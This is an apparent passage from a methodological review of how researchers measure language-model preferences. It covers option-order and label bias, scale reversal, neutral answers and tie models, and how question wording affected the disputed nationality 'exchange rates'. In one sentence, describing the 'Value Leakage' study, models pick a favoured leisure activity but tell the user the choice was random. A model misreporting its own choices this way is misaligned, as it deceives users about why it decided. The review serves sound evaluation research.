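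Whichever correction researchers use, they should keep the results for each order. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark in which models judge research ideas, separately reports the pairs whose winner changes with the order, because averaging would hide them. It also counts the two orders of a pair as one observation. Treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size.

### When "always A" means indifference

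Mazeika and colleagues count a model that always answers "A" as indifferent. They argue that models express indifference by picking the same letter every time when they have no other way to express it.

Their main example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. The model therefore responded to the content of the options, and gave the same letter in both orders only when the two were close in value. The researchers also found that averaging the orders made utilities much better at predicting unseen choices across a wide range of models.

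Both findings are consistent with indifference, but also with an ordinary position bias. Under the formula above, a model's most probable answer stays in the same position whenever α is larger than the difference between the options. GPT-4o could mildly prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer "A" in both orders. Averaging would also improve predictions in that case, because it removes a bias unrelated to the outcomes.

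A more precise test would use smaller changes in the sum. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, an extra $100 should change its choice. If it kept answering "A" at $3,100 and $3,500, it would either be ignoring small differences or have a preference too weak to overcome the bias. Going straight to $10,000 can't distinguish these cases from exact indifference.

Buchanan and Foster provide better evidence for the indifference reading. They showed seven open-weight models three kinds of portfolio pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position each time:

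| Type of pair | Share decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a better return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| The two have equal utility according to the fitted model | 42% |

A constant bias would also produce this pattern, since it matters most when the options are close. But the researchers also offered the models two identical portfolios. On ordinary trade-offs, they estimated a bias of 1.38 for Qwen 3 14B, which predicts an 80–20 split between identical options. The actual split averaged 99.95 to 0.05. The bias was much stronger when the options were identical, as expected if the model falls back on a fixed letter in a tie. Google's Gemma 2 9B didn't show this effect. It split 60–40 on identical portfolios, which is more even than the 67–33 its estimated bias predicts.

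*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, by Won, Jang and Kim (2026), gives stronger evidence against reading an even split as indifference. They tested nine models on 18 workplace and value dilemmas in Korean, such as consistency against mercy, and collected 20 answers to each dilemma in each option order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in both orders. Counterbalancing averages the two orders, which gives 50% for each option, the same result as for a model that finds the two sides equal.

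Won and colleagues call a dilemma *position-locked* if the model's most common letter is the same in both orders. A model that chose between the two letters with equal probability for every answer would be locked on 34% of dilemmas on average, or about six of the 18. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus 4.8 on 11, both more than chance would readily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which is too few to rule out chance.

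The researchers then changed how they accessed the models but kept the dilemmas the same. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line tool, seven through its programming interface, and four through the programming interface with reasoning enabled. The researchers also scored how one-sided its choices were, from 0 if every dilemma split evenly to 1 if the model always picked the same option. The score was 0.34 with the command-line tool, 0.66 with the programming interface, and 0.64 with reasoning added. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was allowed to reason, its locks fell from 18 to four and its score rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

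The fixed letters disappeared under a new interface, which suggests they did not express a stable indifference between the options. Won and colleagues stress that the later answers may not be the models' true preferences either, since reasoning might create a preference that was not there before. But an auditor who had used only the command-line tool would have described Opus 4.8 as close to neutral, even though its index was 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where its letter followed the content.

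Some of those letters may instead have meant "it depends". Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 74 of 720 answers through the programming interface, but never refused through the command-line tool. In some cases it refused because a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation.

It is unclear whether newer models lock less. When Won and colleagues gave two generations of Claude the 18 dilemmas in Korean under the same reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 was locked on three and Opus 4.8 on four, too small a gap to show a difference. In a separate English run with other settings, Opus 5 was locked on at most one, even when it did no visible reasoning. Reasoning does not always reduce the bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their thinking before choosing, the bias grew in all four, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

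These results suggest reading a fixed letter as indifference only when the model's letter follows the content on other questions in the same setting and a modest improvement to either option changes its choice. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked questions beside any measure of how decisive a model is, and comparing that share with what would be expected by chance.

### Changing the labels

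In most forced-choice prompts, option A is also the first option, so α combines a preference for the position with a preference for the letter. To separate the two, researchers must sometimes label the first option B. They can also draw the letters at random, as Chawla and colleagues did, but averaging over random letters shrinks a preference just as averaging over orders does.

Oh and Demberg (2025) tested the effect of labels in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* by repeating Takemoto's earlier study, which used Moral Machine dilemmas. Each prompt describes two outcomes of a car's brake failure and asks which is better, "Case 1" or "Case 2". With the original prompt, Meta's Llama 2 7B gave nearly the same results as in Takemoto's study, including preferences for saving more people and for saving men over women. Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the model's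 decisions, often reversing them. Swapping "Case 1" and "Case 2" between the scenarios also noticeably changed the measured preferences.

Oh and Demberg found a related problem in how Takemoto had generated the scenarios. The characteristics under study were unevenly distributed between the two labels, which can make a label preference look like a moral one. If "Case 1" saves the younger group in 60% of the scenarios, a model that always answers "Case 1" will save the young 60% of the time and the old 40%, even though age played no part in its answers. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several characteristics. The models remained accurate when the prompt changed if the scenario had a clear right answer. Similarly, position never decided the portfolio choices in which one option was better on both counts.

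Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later checks found smaller label effects. GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when Mazeika and colleagues replaced A and B with other pairs of labels. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen labels in 2026 and found no meaningful difference. Both teams used newer models but also balanced the order of the options, and either could help explain the smaller effects.

### Reversing a survey scale

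Survey questions with more than two possible answers raise the same problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale. They switched off random sampling and asked each question three times. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025.

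In one comparison, they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Very important" in one version and "Not at all important" in the other. In a second, they asked the model to reply with either the number alone or the full text of the answer.

To judge the size of the effects, they converted answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with human answers from 15 countries. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model's average would shift by about 0.11 if a third of its answers moved one step in the same direction. All five models changed their answers significantly, and the effects of format were often larger than the standard deviation between countries.

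A change of format can move a model's answers further than the typical distance between countries, which is a serious problem for claims about which country's opinions the model shares. Such a shift is weaker evidence about whether the model holds a firm view on a particular question, because country averages differ much less than individual people do.

The reversal also can't show why the answers moved. The number 2 stays in second place in both versions, but its meaning changes from "Rather important" to "Not very important", so a model that habitually answers 2 could be favouring either the number or its position. Averaging the two versions would put this model exactly in the middle of the scale and make it look moderate, just as counterbalancing makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent.

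*Stance Drift* (2026), a more recent study of how AI-mediated communication distorts people's messages, found a much smaller effect. Reversing the order of its answer choices changed its main measure from 0.570 to 0.584. That measure summarises many answers, so larger changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

### Free-form replies and JSON

The required reply format can also affect the scores. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small models released in 2025, chose which of two tasks they wanted to do. The twelve tasks ranged from writing a poem to planning a deadly pandemic, and included "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models either replied freely or filled in a JSON form, a structured format that software can read, that required them to name one of the two tasks.

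The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the choices and set "Do nothing" to zero. Each task's score had the same sign in both formats and both models, so the models ranked the same tasks above doing nothing. The scores differed substantially in size between formats, and for some tasks the margins of error did not overlap.

JSON itself may not be the cause, because the two formats differed in other ways. A free reply gave the models room to reason and let them refuse, and both models often refused when they had to choose between two harmful tasks. It also required another model, GPT-4.1 nano, to work out which task they had chosen. Because Bradley–Terry scores depend on how consistent the choices are, a format that makes answers more random will bring all the scores closer to zero even if the ranking stays the same.

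A strict reply format can also hide what a model would otherwise have written. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio prompts, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on replies other than A or B. A format that allows only those two letters redistributes that quarter between them, and the final score doesn't show that the other replies were ever likely.

Free replies carry the opposite risk, that the parser will record a choice the model didn't make. On one of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". Their original parser recorded a letter from these sentences as the model's choice, which made the dilemma look position-locked. When they accepted only replies that began with A or B, the lock disappeared. A separate parsing fault gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an index of 0.11, close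 to complete neutrality. When they collected its answers again without the fault, the index was 0.80. They caught both errors because they had saved the models' full replies as well as the extracted letters.

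## Neutral answers and ties

When Claude Opus 4.8 answers "B" in both option orders, it is hard to tell whether it is indifferent, undecided or just picking the second option. Researchers can try to resolve this by letting the model say that it has no preference, but that can completely change the measured values, and they then have to interpret and score the neutral answers.

### What a forced choice can't record

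When a researcher asks a model the same A-or-B question 20 times, a model with a strong preference will choose the same option every time. A model with a slight preference will too, if the researcher always takes the most probable reply. An indifferent model might split its answers evenly or always pick the option in the same position. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), xAI's Grok 3 had to choose among four meaningless labels, and in all 50 requests it picked whichever label came first.

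A model that would say "it depends" can still look decisive if it assumes the same situation every time it answers. Two options can also be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equal, even when the chooser has all the facts. Someone torn between becoming a surgeon and a violinist may stay torn when the surgeon's salary rises by $100, though the raise would make surgery the better choice if the two careers had been exactly equal.

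Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may leave some pairs unranked, and they call these cases "preferential gaps". They still interpret larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign that these models' preferences are becoming complete. The A-or-B question can't establish this, because it gives a model no way to leave a pair unranked.

Inferring ties from inconsistent choices doesn't work well either. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak's 1959 warning that counting every inconsistency as indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". A more direct method is to let people choose several options at once. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, did this with 138 people and 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, and their preferences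 included at least one real tie, typically more than three. Coherent preferences can therefore contain ties, and a format without a neutral option turns each tie into a choice.

### One life against another

Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral option produced the finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They took the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis in *Utility Engineering* and asked GPT-4o about every pair in both orders, three times each, for 330 answers per format. Option A was to save a person from one country, and Option B was to save a person from the other.

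In one format, GPT-4o rated its preference from 1 ("Strongly prefer Option A") to 5 ("Strongly prefer Option B"), with 3 meaning "No preference". It answered 3 every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other format, which had four points and no midpoint, the countries' scores differed.

The four-point scale has no neutral option. Its points convert to 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so every answer is at least 0.17 away from the neutral value of 0.5. But always giving the same rating can't explain the unequal scores, because the effect would have cancelled out across the two orders. The answers must have varied with the countries or from one draw to the next.

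The two prompts differ only in the midpoint, so comparing them isolates the effect of a neutral option on a rating scale. The comparison is a less direct test of the original result. Mazeika and colleagues asked models only to choose A or B, not to rate the strength of their preference, and varied the number of lives on each side. Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life. They say in a footnote that they reproduced the broad finding of unequal values, but quantified it by averaging ratings instead of deriving exchange rates from fitted curves. Their experiment therefore can't show what the exchange rates would have been with a neutral option.

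Khan and colleagues read the midpoint answers as "equal valuation of human lives", but "no preference" is a weaker statement. A model could also choose it because it treats lives as incomparable or declines to rank people at all. Adding pairs with a clear answer, such as one life against a thousand, would help separate these readings. If GPT-4o still answered 3, the midpoint would be a way of declining the question.

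### Neutral answers in *Mind the Gap*

Mahajan and colleagues tested neutral options on a larger scale, with 24 models, 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas. The values and dilemmas came from another team, which drew the values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the dilemmas. In a dilemma, the model might be an AI system monitoring a clinical trial.

To measure stated preferences, Mahajan and colleagues asked which of two values should take priority when they conflict. They asked about every pair of 16 values in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions, and ranked the values by the share of decisive answers that favored each one. To measure revealed preferences, they used the action chosen in each dilemma, counting a win for the values behind it and a loss for those behind the rejected action. They then ranked the values using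 Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one.

Besides forced choice, the researchers used an *expanded* format that added two answers, one for treating both options as equal and one for "it depends" or "cannot decide". They switched off random sampling and excluded both neutral answers from the rankings.

Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of the stated answers, depending on the model. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B mostly chose "depends", while Google's Gemma 3 4B chose "equal" in about 70% of cases. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose an action, but some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all of them.

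The researchers then compared each model's stated and revealed rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks, then for 16 values

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (16 × 255).

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The results depended heavily on the format:

| Stated format | Revealed format | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
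| Expanded | Forced | Rose markedly; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 means that a value's two ranks typically differ by about 3.6 places instead of 5.8. The dilemmas used the same forced format both times, so the whole improvement comes from the change in how stated values were measured. A study using only forced choices would have found that this model's stated values barely match its choices, while one that allowed neutral answers in the abstract questions would have found a fairly close match.

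Many of the rankings behind the low correlations in the bottom row are based on very little data, so these correlations don't show that the models' stated values contradict their choices. Mahajan and colleagues left out models with neutrality rates above 99%, but a model just below that limit in the dilemmas would have about 30 decisive answers from which to rank 16 values. The researchers call the correlation an unreliable summary in this condition.

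The researchers also added each model's stated ranking from the expanded format to its instructions and told it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. A few models' choices moved closer to the ranking, but many moved further away, including those of all the Claude models. A ranking of abstract values may be too crude a guide to detailed cases, even for the model that produced it.

### What dropping ties does

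Excluding neutral answers can turn very little evidence into an extreme score. Suppose a model that is forced to choose between truthfulness and privacy picks truthfulness 11 times out of 20. With a neutral option, it picks truthfulness once and gives a neutral answer 19 times. Excluding the neutral answers raises truthfulness's share from 55% to 100%, based on a single choice.

| Score for truthfulness | 11 wins, 9 losses | 1 win, 19 neutral |
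|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers dropped | 55% | 100% |
| Neutral answers counted as half a win | 55% | 52.5% |
| Wins as a share of all answers | 55% | 5% |

The 100% score comes from a single answer. A model that chose sides at random, but took a side only once, would also score either 100% or 0%. The 95% confidence interval for one win out of one runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the score is almost no evidence of how strong the preference is.

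Mahajan and colleagues argue that keeping neutral answers would fill the rankings with ties. The rise in Llama 3.1 405B's correlation supports this, since discarding weak, noisy comparisons should make the remaining ranking a better predictor of behaviour.

But excluding neutral answers also changes which opponents each value is scored against. Suppose a model gives a non-neutral answer about creativity only when the alternative is adaptability, and then always picks creativity. Creativity has a win rate of 100%. If truthfulness beats 12 of the 14 values other than creativity, its win rate is 86%, so creativity ranks higher even though the model never chose it over truthfulness. A Bradley–Terry model would reduce this problem by accounting for the strength of each value's opponents.

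One way to test whether selection explains the higher correlation is to recompute the correlation from the forced answers, using only the pairs on which the model also took a side in the expanded format. If it rises just as much, the gain comes from selecting those pairs. If it doesn't, the extra options must have changed the answers themselves.

Evidence from another field suggests that excluding neutral answers does not always have the same effect. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied social bias in ten open-weight models, using questions without enough information for a correct answer, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach maths. They asked each question in both orders, first with two options and then with a third, "Prefer not to answer". They measured bias as the share of answers for one side minus the share for the other,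 so a 75–25 split gives a gap of 50 percentage points.

If neutral answers remove weak preferences and leave strong ones, the gap should widen among the answers that remain. In the gender results, it widened in some tests and narrowed in others:

| Benchmark | Share of neutral answers | Gap widened by 5 points or more | Gap narrowed by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (stereotyped sentences) | 0.4–19.6% | 1 model | 0 models |
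| RedditBias (stereotyped sentences) | 0.5–43.6% | 4 models | 0 models |
| DecodingTrust (who wrote a toxic sentence) | 0–84.0% | 3 models | 0 models |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who gets an advantage) | 38.4–98.0% | 2 models | 4 models |
| BBQ (ambiguous situations) | 80.5–99.7% | 0 models | 9 models |

Marcuzzi and colleagues call the effect marginal and say the remaining choices closely mirror the forced ones. That fits StereoSet but not the results as a whole, since the gap moved by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 cases. On BBQ, Qwen 3.6 35B gave neutral answers 95.3% of the time, and its gap fell from 34.2 points to 5.4. When a model takes a side so rarely, the few choices it makes may poorly predict what it would choose if forced.

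### Keeping ties in the score

People who rank sports teams face the same problem with draws. *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (2024) lists several simple fixes, such as ignoring draws, giving each team half a win, or picking a winner at random. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that earlier work on chatbot rankings counted a tie as half a win for each chatbot. Using half wins keeps every answer, but it treats 20 neutral answers the same as 10 wins and 10 losses.

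Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model instead give ties a probability of their own. The Davidson model, published in 1970, adds one number, ν, for how readily the model gives neutral answers. Up to a common factor that makes the three probabilities add to 1, it sets

P(i wins) ∝ exp(θi)

P(j wins) ∝ exp(θj)

P(tie) ∝ ν · exp((θi + θj)/2).

Ties are most likely when the two scores are equal, and their probability is then ν/(ν + 2). A model is therefore neutral on a third of evenly matched pairs when ν = 1 and on 95% of them when ν = 38.

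The value of ν changes what one win and 19 neutral answers mean. A researcher can estimate it from all of a model's comparisons together and then find the score gap that best fits a particular pair:

| ν | Neutral answers on evenly matched pairs | Best-fitting gap for 1 win and 19 neutral answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.60 |
| 38 | 95% | 1.79 |

The 19 neutral answers are strong evidence that this pair is close if the model usually picks one option, but they are little evidence about the pair if it is neutral about nearly everything. In the second case the single win counts for more. It is still only one answer, so the gap of 1.79 has a very wide margin of error. Dropping the ties would make the best-fitting gap infinite in all three cases.

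The Rao–Kupper model, published in 1967, treats a tie as a difference too small to notice. One option wins only if it comes out ahead by more than a threshold t:

P(i wins) = σ(θi − θj − t)

P(j wins) = σ(θj − θi − t),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With a true gap of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, option i wins 38% of the time, j wins 18%, and 44% of answers are ties.

Whether researchers can safely drop ties depends on which of these models they use. In the Davidson model, the decisive answers follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so excluding ties loses data but doesn't bias the estimated gap. In the Rao–Kupper model, excluding them exaggerates the gap. In the example, i wins 67% of the decisive answers, which implies a gap of 0.73 instead of 0.5. As the threshold rises and ties become more common, the inferred gap approaches twice the true one. Researchers can fit both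 models and see which better predicts answers not used in the fitting.

A simpler method may be enough if only a ranking is needed. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that when every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Davidson model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. It also describes combining a tie term with a home-advantage term. Researchers studying language models could use the home-advantage term to represent the advantage of being listed first, and so estimate position bias and neutrality together.

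All these methods treat a neutral answer as a sign that two scores are close. That assumption suits "equal" better than "depends", because a model might say "depends" about truthfulness and privacy when either can matter enormously in a particular case. It would be better to record the two answers separately and check whether "depends" becomes rarer as the score gap grows. If it doesn't, "depends" isn't measuring closeness. The Davidson model also can't represent circular preferences, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing them into a single ranking can distort the result.

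### Should researchers force a choice?

The main argument for forced choice is that a neutral answer can hide a consistent lean. In the DecodingTrust test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had to say whether a man or a woman was more likely to have written a toxic sentence. Under forced choice, it picked the man about 92% of the time. With a neutral option, it declined to answer 48% of the time and picked the man in nearly all the remaining cases. The man's share of answers fell from about 92% to 52%, so roughly five in six neutral answers replaced a choice of the man. An auditor who saw only the 48% neutral rate might have concluded that the model was even-handed.

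Models can also describe a choice as random when it isn't. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a model to break a tie by choosing at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation, even when they could use a clock to randomise. They mostly told the user the choice was random. Some models do better when explicitly asked to randomise. Under that instruction, Marcuzzi and colleagues still found a gender gap of 59 points on StereoSet for Llama 3.1 70B, but a gap of only about 5 points, in the opposite direction, for the newer Qwen 3.6 35B.

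Developers may also have trained the model to give neutral answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that frequent neutral answers can be "a defensive alignment strategy rather than a genuine absence of bias". GPT-4o's unbroken run of midpoints is consistent with this, since a model trained not to rank people by nationality would answer that way. But training also produced the lean that appears under forced choice, so a model that declines to rank lives whenever it can is showing behaviour as genuine as that lean.

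The case against forced choice is that the preferences it produces may have no bearing on what the model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' forced choices between outcomes, including lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

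A panel of three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead told the models to try as hard as possible, their work beat work done without that instruction 76.8% of the time.

Both figures exclude ties between the judges. If half the comparisons had been ties, counting them as half wins would reduce 76.8% to 63.4% but leave 51.2% almost unchanged, so the finding that preferences made no difference doesn't depend on excluding ties.

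Readers of *do llms have desires*, Ackerman's online summary of the study, objected that the models might already have been doing their best or might have recognised the competition as fake. Ackerman replied that the models did better work when told to try harder, so they had not already been doing their best. The models also wrote worse entries when the funding promised in the same kind of prompt was for something harmful, such as bioweapons research, which suggests that they took the stated consequences into account.

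Other behaviour does follow measured preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 72 possible recipients of donations, then asked them which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings from the comparisons and from the advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The test is only partly demanding, because the advice was itself a choice between two options.

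The models had more freedom in a second question, where they advised on how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients. They could have recommended an even split of about $2,778 each, but they recommended more for the recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91. The researchers had prompted the models to begin with a statement of compliance, which discouraged refusals but still allowed an even split. As in Zhou and Ackerman's study, the preferences had no detectable effect on performance in complex tasks.

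Forced choices therefore seem to predict what a model will pick or recommend better than they predict how hard it will work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) adds evidence from 20 models that had to perform the tasks they chose. The models showed stable dispositions, such as avoiding tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

A model's lean towards lives in one country could matter if an aid agency asked it to choose a single place to send help, because that question would also be a forced choice. If the agency let the model recommend an even split, GPT-4o's midpoint answers might better predict its recommendation. Asking about each pair in both formats would show which choices the model makes only when it can't decline.

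## Question wording and the surrounding task

Changing the wording of a question can change the results even when the options, their order and the permitted answers stay the same. A *paraphrase* asks the same question in other words, so a model with a stable preference should give the same answer. Other rewordings change how the model interprets the question, and a new answer may then be consistent with the old one. For example, a parent asked which of two children passing would be better news might name the one who usually fails, yet refuse to choose when asked which child should pass.

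Some rewordings keep the facts but change the emphasis. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested this by asking models for advice on high-stakes decisions and describing the same odds as either gains or losses. The framing changed the advice of all seven models, with the largest effect when a good outcome was unlikely. The researchers then rewrote the prompts as ordinary conversation for three of the models. Switching from gains to losses changed the type of recommendation in 36.8% of matched cases with the original prompts and 34.2% with the conversational ones, and the average shift in risk was 0.363 with both. A model's answers can therefore change little under paraphrase and still depend heavily on how the question presents the facts.

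### Choosing between rescues or between pieces of news

Mazeika and colleagues' question describes its two options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. A model could take this as asking which of two pieces of news it would rather hear. The claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life is based on answers to this question, but it suggests that the model was choosing whom to save.

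A commenter who reran parts of the study with its published code argued that this reading could explain some of the alarming results. Someone who hears that a person survived malaria also learns that the person had it. Because malaria is common in Nigeria but rare in the United States, news that an American survived it might point to an outbreak, while the same news about a Nigerian is simply good.

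In terms of expected utility, the value of a piece of news is

value of news = E[U | news] − E[U],

where E[U] is the expected utility of the world before hearing the news and E[U | news] is the expected utility afterwards. Suppose a model values every rescue at 1. If the American case also raises the expected harm from malaria by 0.6, the news is worth 0.4. If the Nigerian case raises it by only 0.01, the news is worth 0.99. The model will prefer the Nigerian news even though it values both lives equally.

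Mantas Mazeika, the first author, replied that the study's questions mention only "terminal illness", which occurs everywhere, so a model can infer little about a particular country from them. The commenter had chosen malaria as an exaggerated example and thought a weaker version of the problem remained. Neither measured how much a model infers about a country from such wording.

### The disputed $30 answer

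The commenter's suspicion began with a choice given to GPT-4o-mini. In Option A, one Muslim who would otherwise die is saved from terminal illness, and in Option B, "you" receive $30. The model chose the money with 68% probability. When asked to explain such an answer, it wrote that the money offered a tangible benefit, while the other option lacked detail about how saving the life would affect the wider world. The explanation gave no indication that taking the money would leave the person to die.

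That explanation is weak evidence about how the model read the question because, as Mazeika pointed out, models tend to rationalise their answers. The 68% also comes from only one option order. With the money listed first, GPT-4o-mini chose the life 99.999% of the time. Applying the position-bias formula from the section on option order to these two figures gives an advantage of 5.4 for the life and a bias of 6.1 towards the second option. Without the bias, the model would choose the life more than 99% of the time. Position bias could therefore explain the $30 answer even if the model read the question correctly.

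Mazeika could not reproduce the $30 answer. In OpenAI's web interface for testing prompts, the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. The commenter tried again with identical prompts and sometimes got about 60–40 in favour of the money and sometimes about 90–10 in favour of the life. Whichever result came up first tended to recur for a short while. Both agreed that sums of money ranked near the bottom of the fitted scale in this experiment, so the exchange rates between nationalities do not depend on the $30 answer.

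### Stating who dies

The commenter then rewrote the question so that each option also stated what would happen to the people in the other one:

| Version | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 Christians are saved | 500 Muslims are saved |
| Reworded | 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die | 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die |

When the $30 question was reworded so that taking the money meant that the person died, GPT-4o-mini chose the person's life over the money more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first.

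The commenter also reran the full exchange-rate experiments with both versions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities when the options stated who would die, though the exchange rates still weren't exactly one to one.

If the models had already understood the original as a choice about whom to save, spelling out the deaths should have made little difference. The result is therefore good evidence that the size of these exchange rates depends on the wording, but weaker evidence that the models had read the options as news, because the new version changes more than one thing. Both options now mention both groups, so a tendency to favour any option that mentions a particular group would cancel out. Mentioning deaths may also draw more attention to the numbers. The exchange rates could then shrink because the models respond more to quantity,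 even if the gap between the groups stays the same. A cleaner test of the news reading would add only a sentence such as "Exactly one of these will happen" to the original.

Mazeika gave two replies that are hard to reconcile. He first said the team had intended the options as news to be judged against an assumed baseline, not as mutually exclusive outcomes. He agreed the paper should have been clearer about this and said he would expect somewhat different utilities if the question made the options exclusive. Later he argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die" already made the exclusivity clear. The commenter answered that the published plots seemed to use data collected without that phrase, and asked why spelling out the deaths shrank the gaps if the models had understood the choice all along. Mazeika did not answer that question, although he had said earlier that adding the phrase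 barely changed the utilities.

A consistent preference for news of one nationality's survival could still reveal a bias. Mazeika compared it to someone saying they hate people from a certain country, which is worrying even if they never harm anyone. But if the questions are read as asking which news GPT-4o would prefer, the study did not ask it to give up any lives, so "trade" is the wrong word for what the study measured.

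### What "you" refers to

Mazeika and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4o is selfish, because its fitted utilities placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. That conclusion assumes that the model took "you" to mean itself, an AI system. The commenter tested the assumption on GPT-4o-mini by offering years of healthy life to three recipients:

1. "you"
2. "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)"
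3. "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture"

The model valued the years most for the first recipient, much less for the second, and much less again for the third. If it had read the plain "you" as an AI assistant, the reminder in the second version should have changed little. Much of the value it placed on "you" may therefore have come from reading the word as a person, who can benefit from years of healthy life. The commenter ran only a small version of the experiment and did not repeat it on GPT-4o, the model the paper calls selfish. But the same ambiguity could affect other results, since many outcomes in the main experiment also address "you".

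A prompt can make a question's meaning clearer. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) began every conversation by telling the model that it was an AI language model, then said that a future update would improve one of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, and asked which to choose. Yazan adapted 32 qualities from five psychological questionnaires about how people see themselves and put all 496 pairs to four models in both orders.

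Yazan also varied the question in three ways. The update was either for "you" or for "an AI assistant", and either "you" or "the developers" made the choice. Improving one quality either had no effect on the other or reduced it. Combining these gives eight versions of the question and 31,744 answers in total. Starting from the version with "you" in both places and no trade-off, Yazan changed one element at a time and checked whether each quality's win rate moved. Each row of the table covers 128 comparisons, one for each quality in each model:

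| Change to the question | Significant shifts |
|---|---|
| The update is for "an AI assistant" | 16 |
| Improving one quality reduces the other | 7 |
| "The developers" choose | 3 |

The other 358 comparisons showed no significant change. In the starting version, honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons on average and pride only 9.7%. Moral qualities as a group won 62.2% and self-esteem qualities 25.5%. The qualities at the top of each ranking stayed there under the trade-off, and no moral quality fell significantly in any model. In Qwen 3.8 27B, honesty even rose from 50.0% to 77.4%.

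Changing "you" to "an AI assistant" had the largest effect. The models gave more weight to another assistant's self-esteem than to their own. Satisfaction with what one is rose from 8.1% to 41.9% of comparisons won for Gemma 4 31B, and pride rose from 17.7% to 37.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some forms of self-knowledge scored lower. Satisfaction and pride still lost most of their comparisons, so the ranking stayed broadly the same even where individual scores changed a lot.

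Someone can want one thing for themselves and another for a colleague, so these shifts don't show that the models contradicted themselves. The many comparisons without a significant shift are only moderate evidence of stability. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 27B changed their answer in nearly half of their decisive pairs when the options swapped places. Yazan scored those conflicting answers as ties, which makes smaller effects of wording harder to detect in those two models.

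### Five deployment contexts

Users rarely ask a model directly which outcome it prefers. More often, the model makes a value judgement as part of a larger task, such as writing a news article. That task is the judgement's *deployment context*. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities barely changed after a long software log, but the log was unrelated to the questions and gave the model no reason to answer differently.

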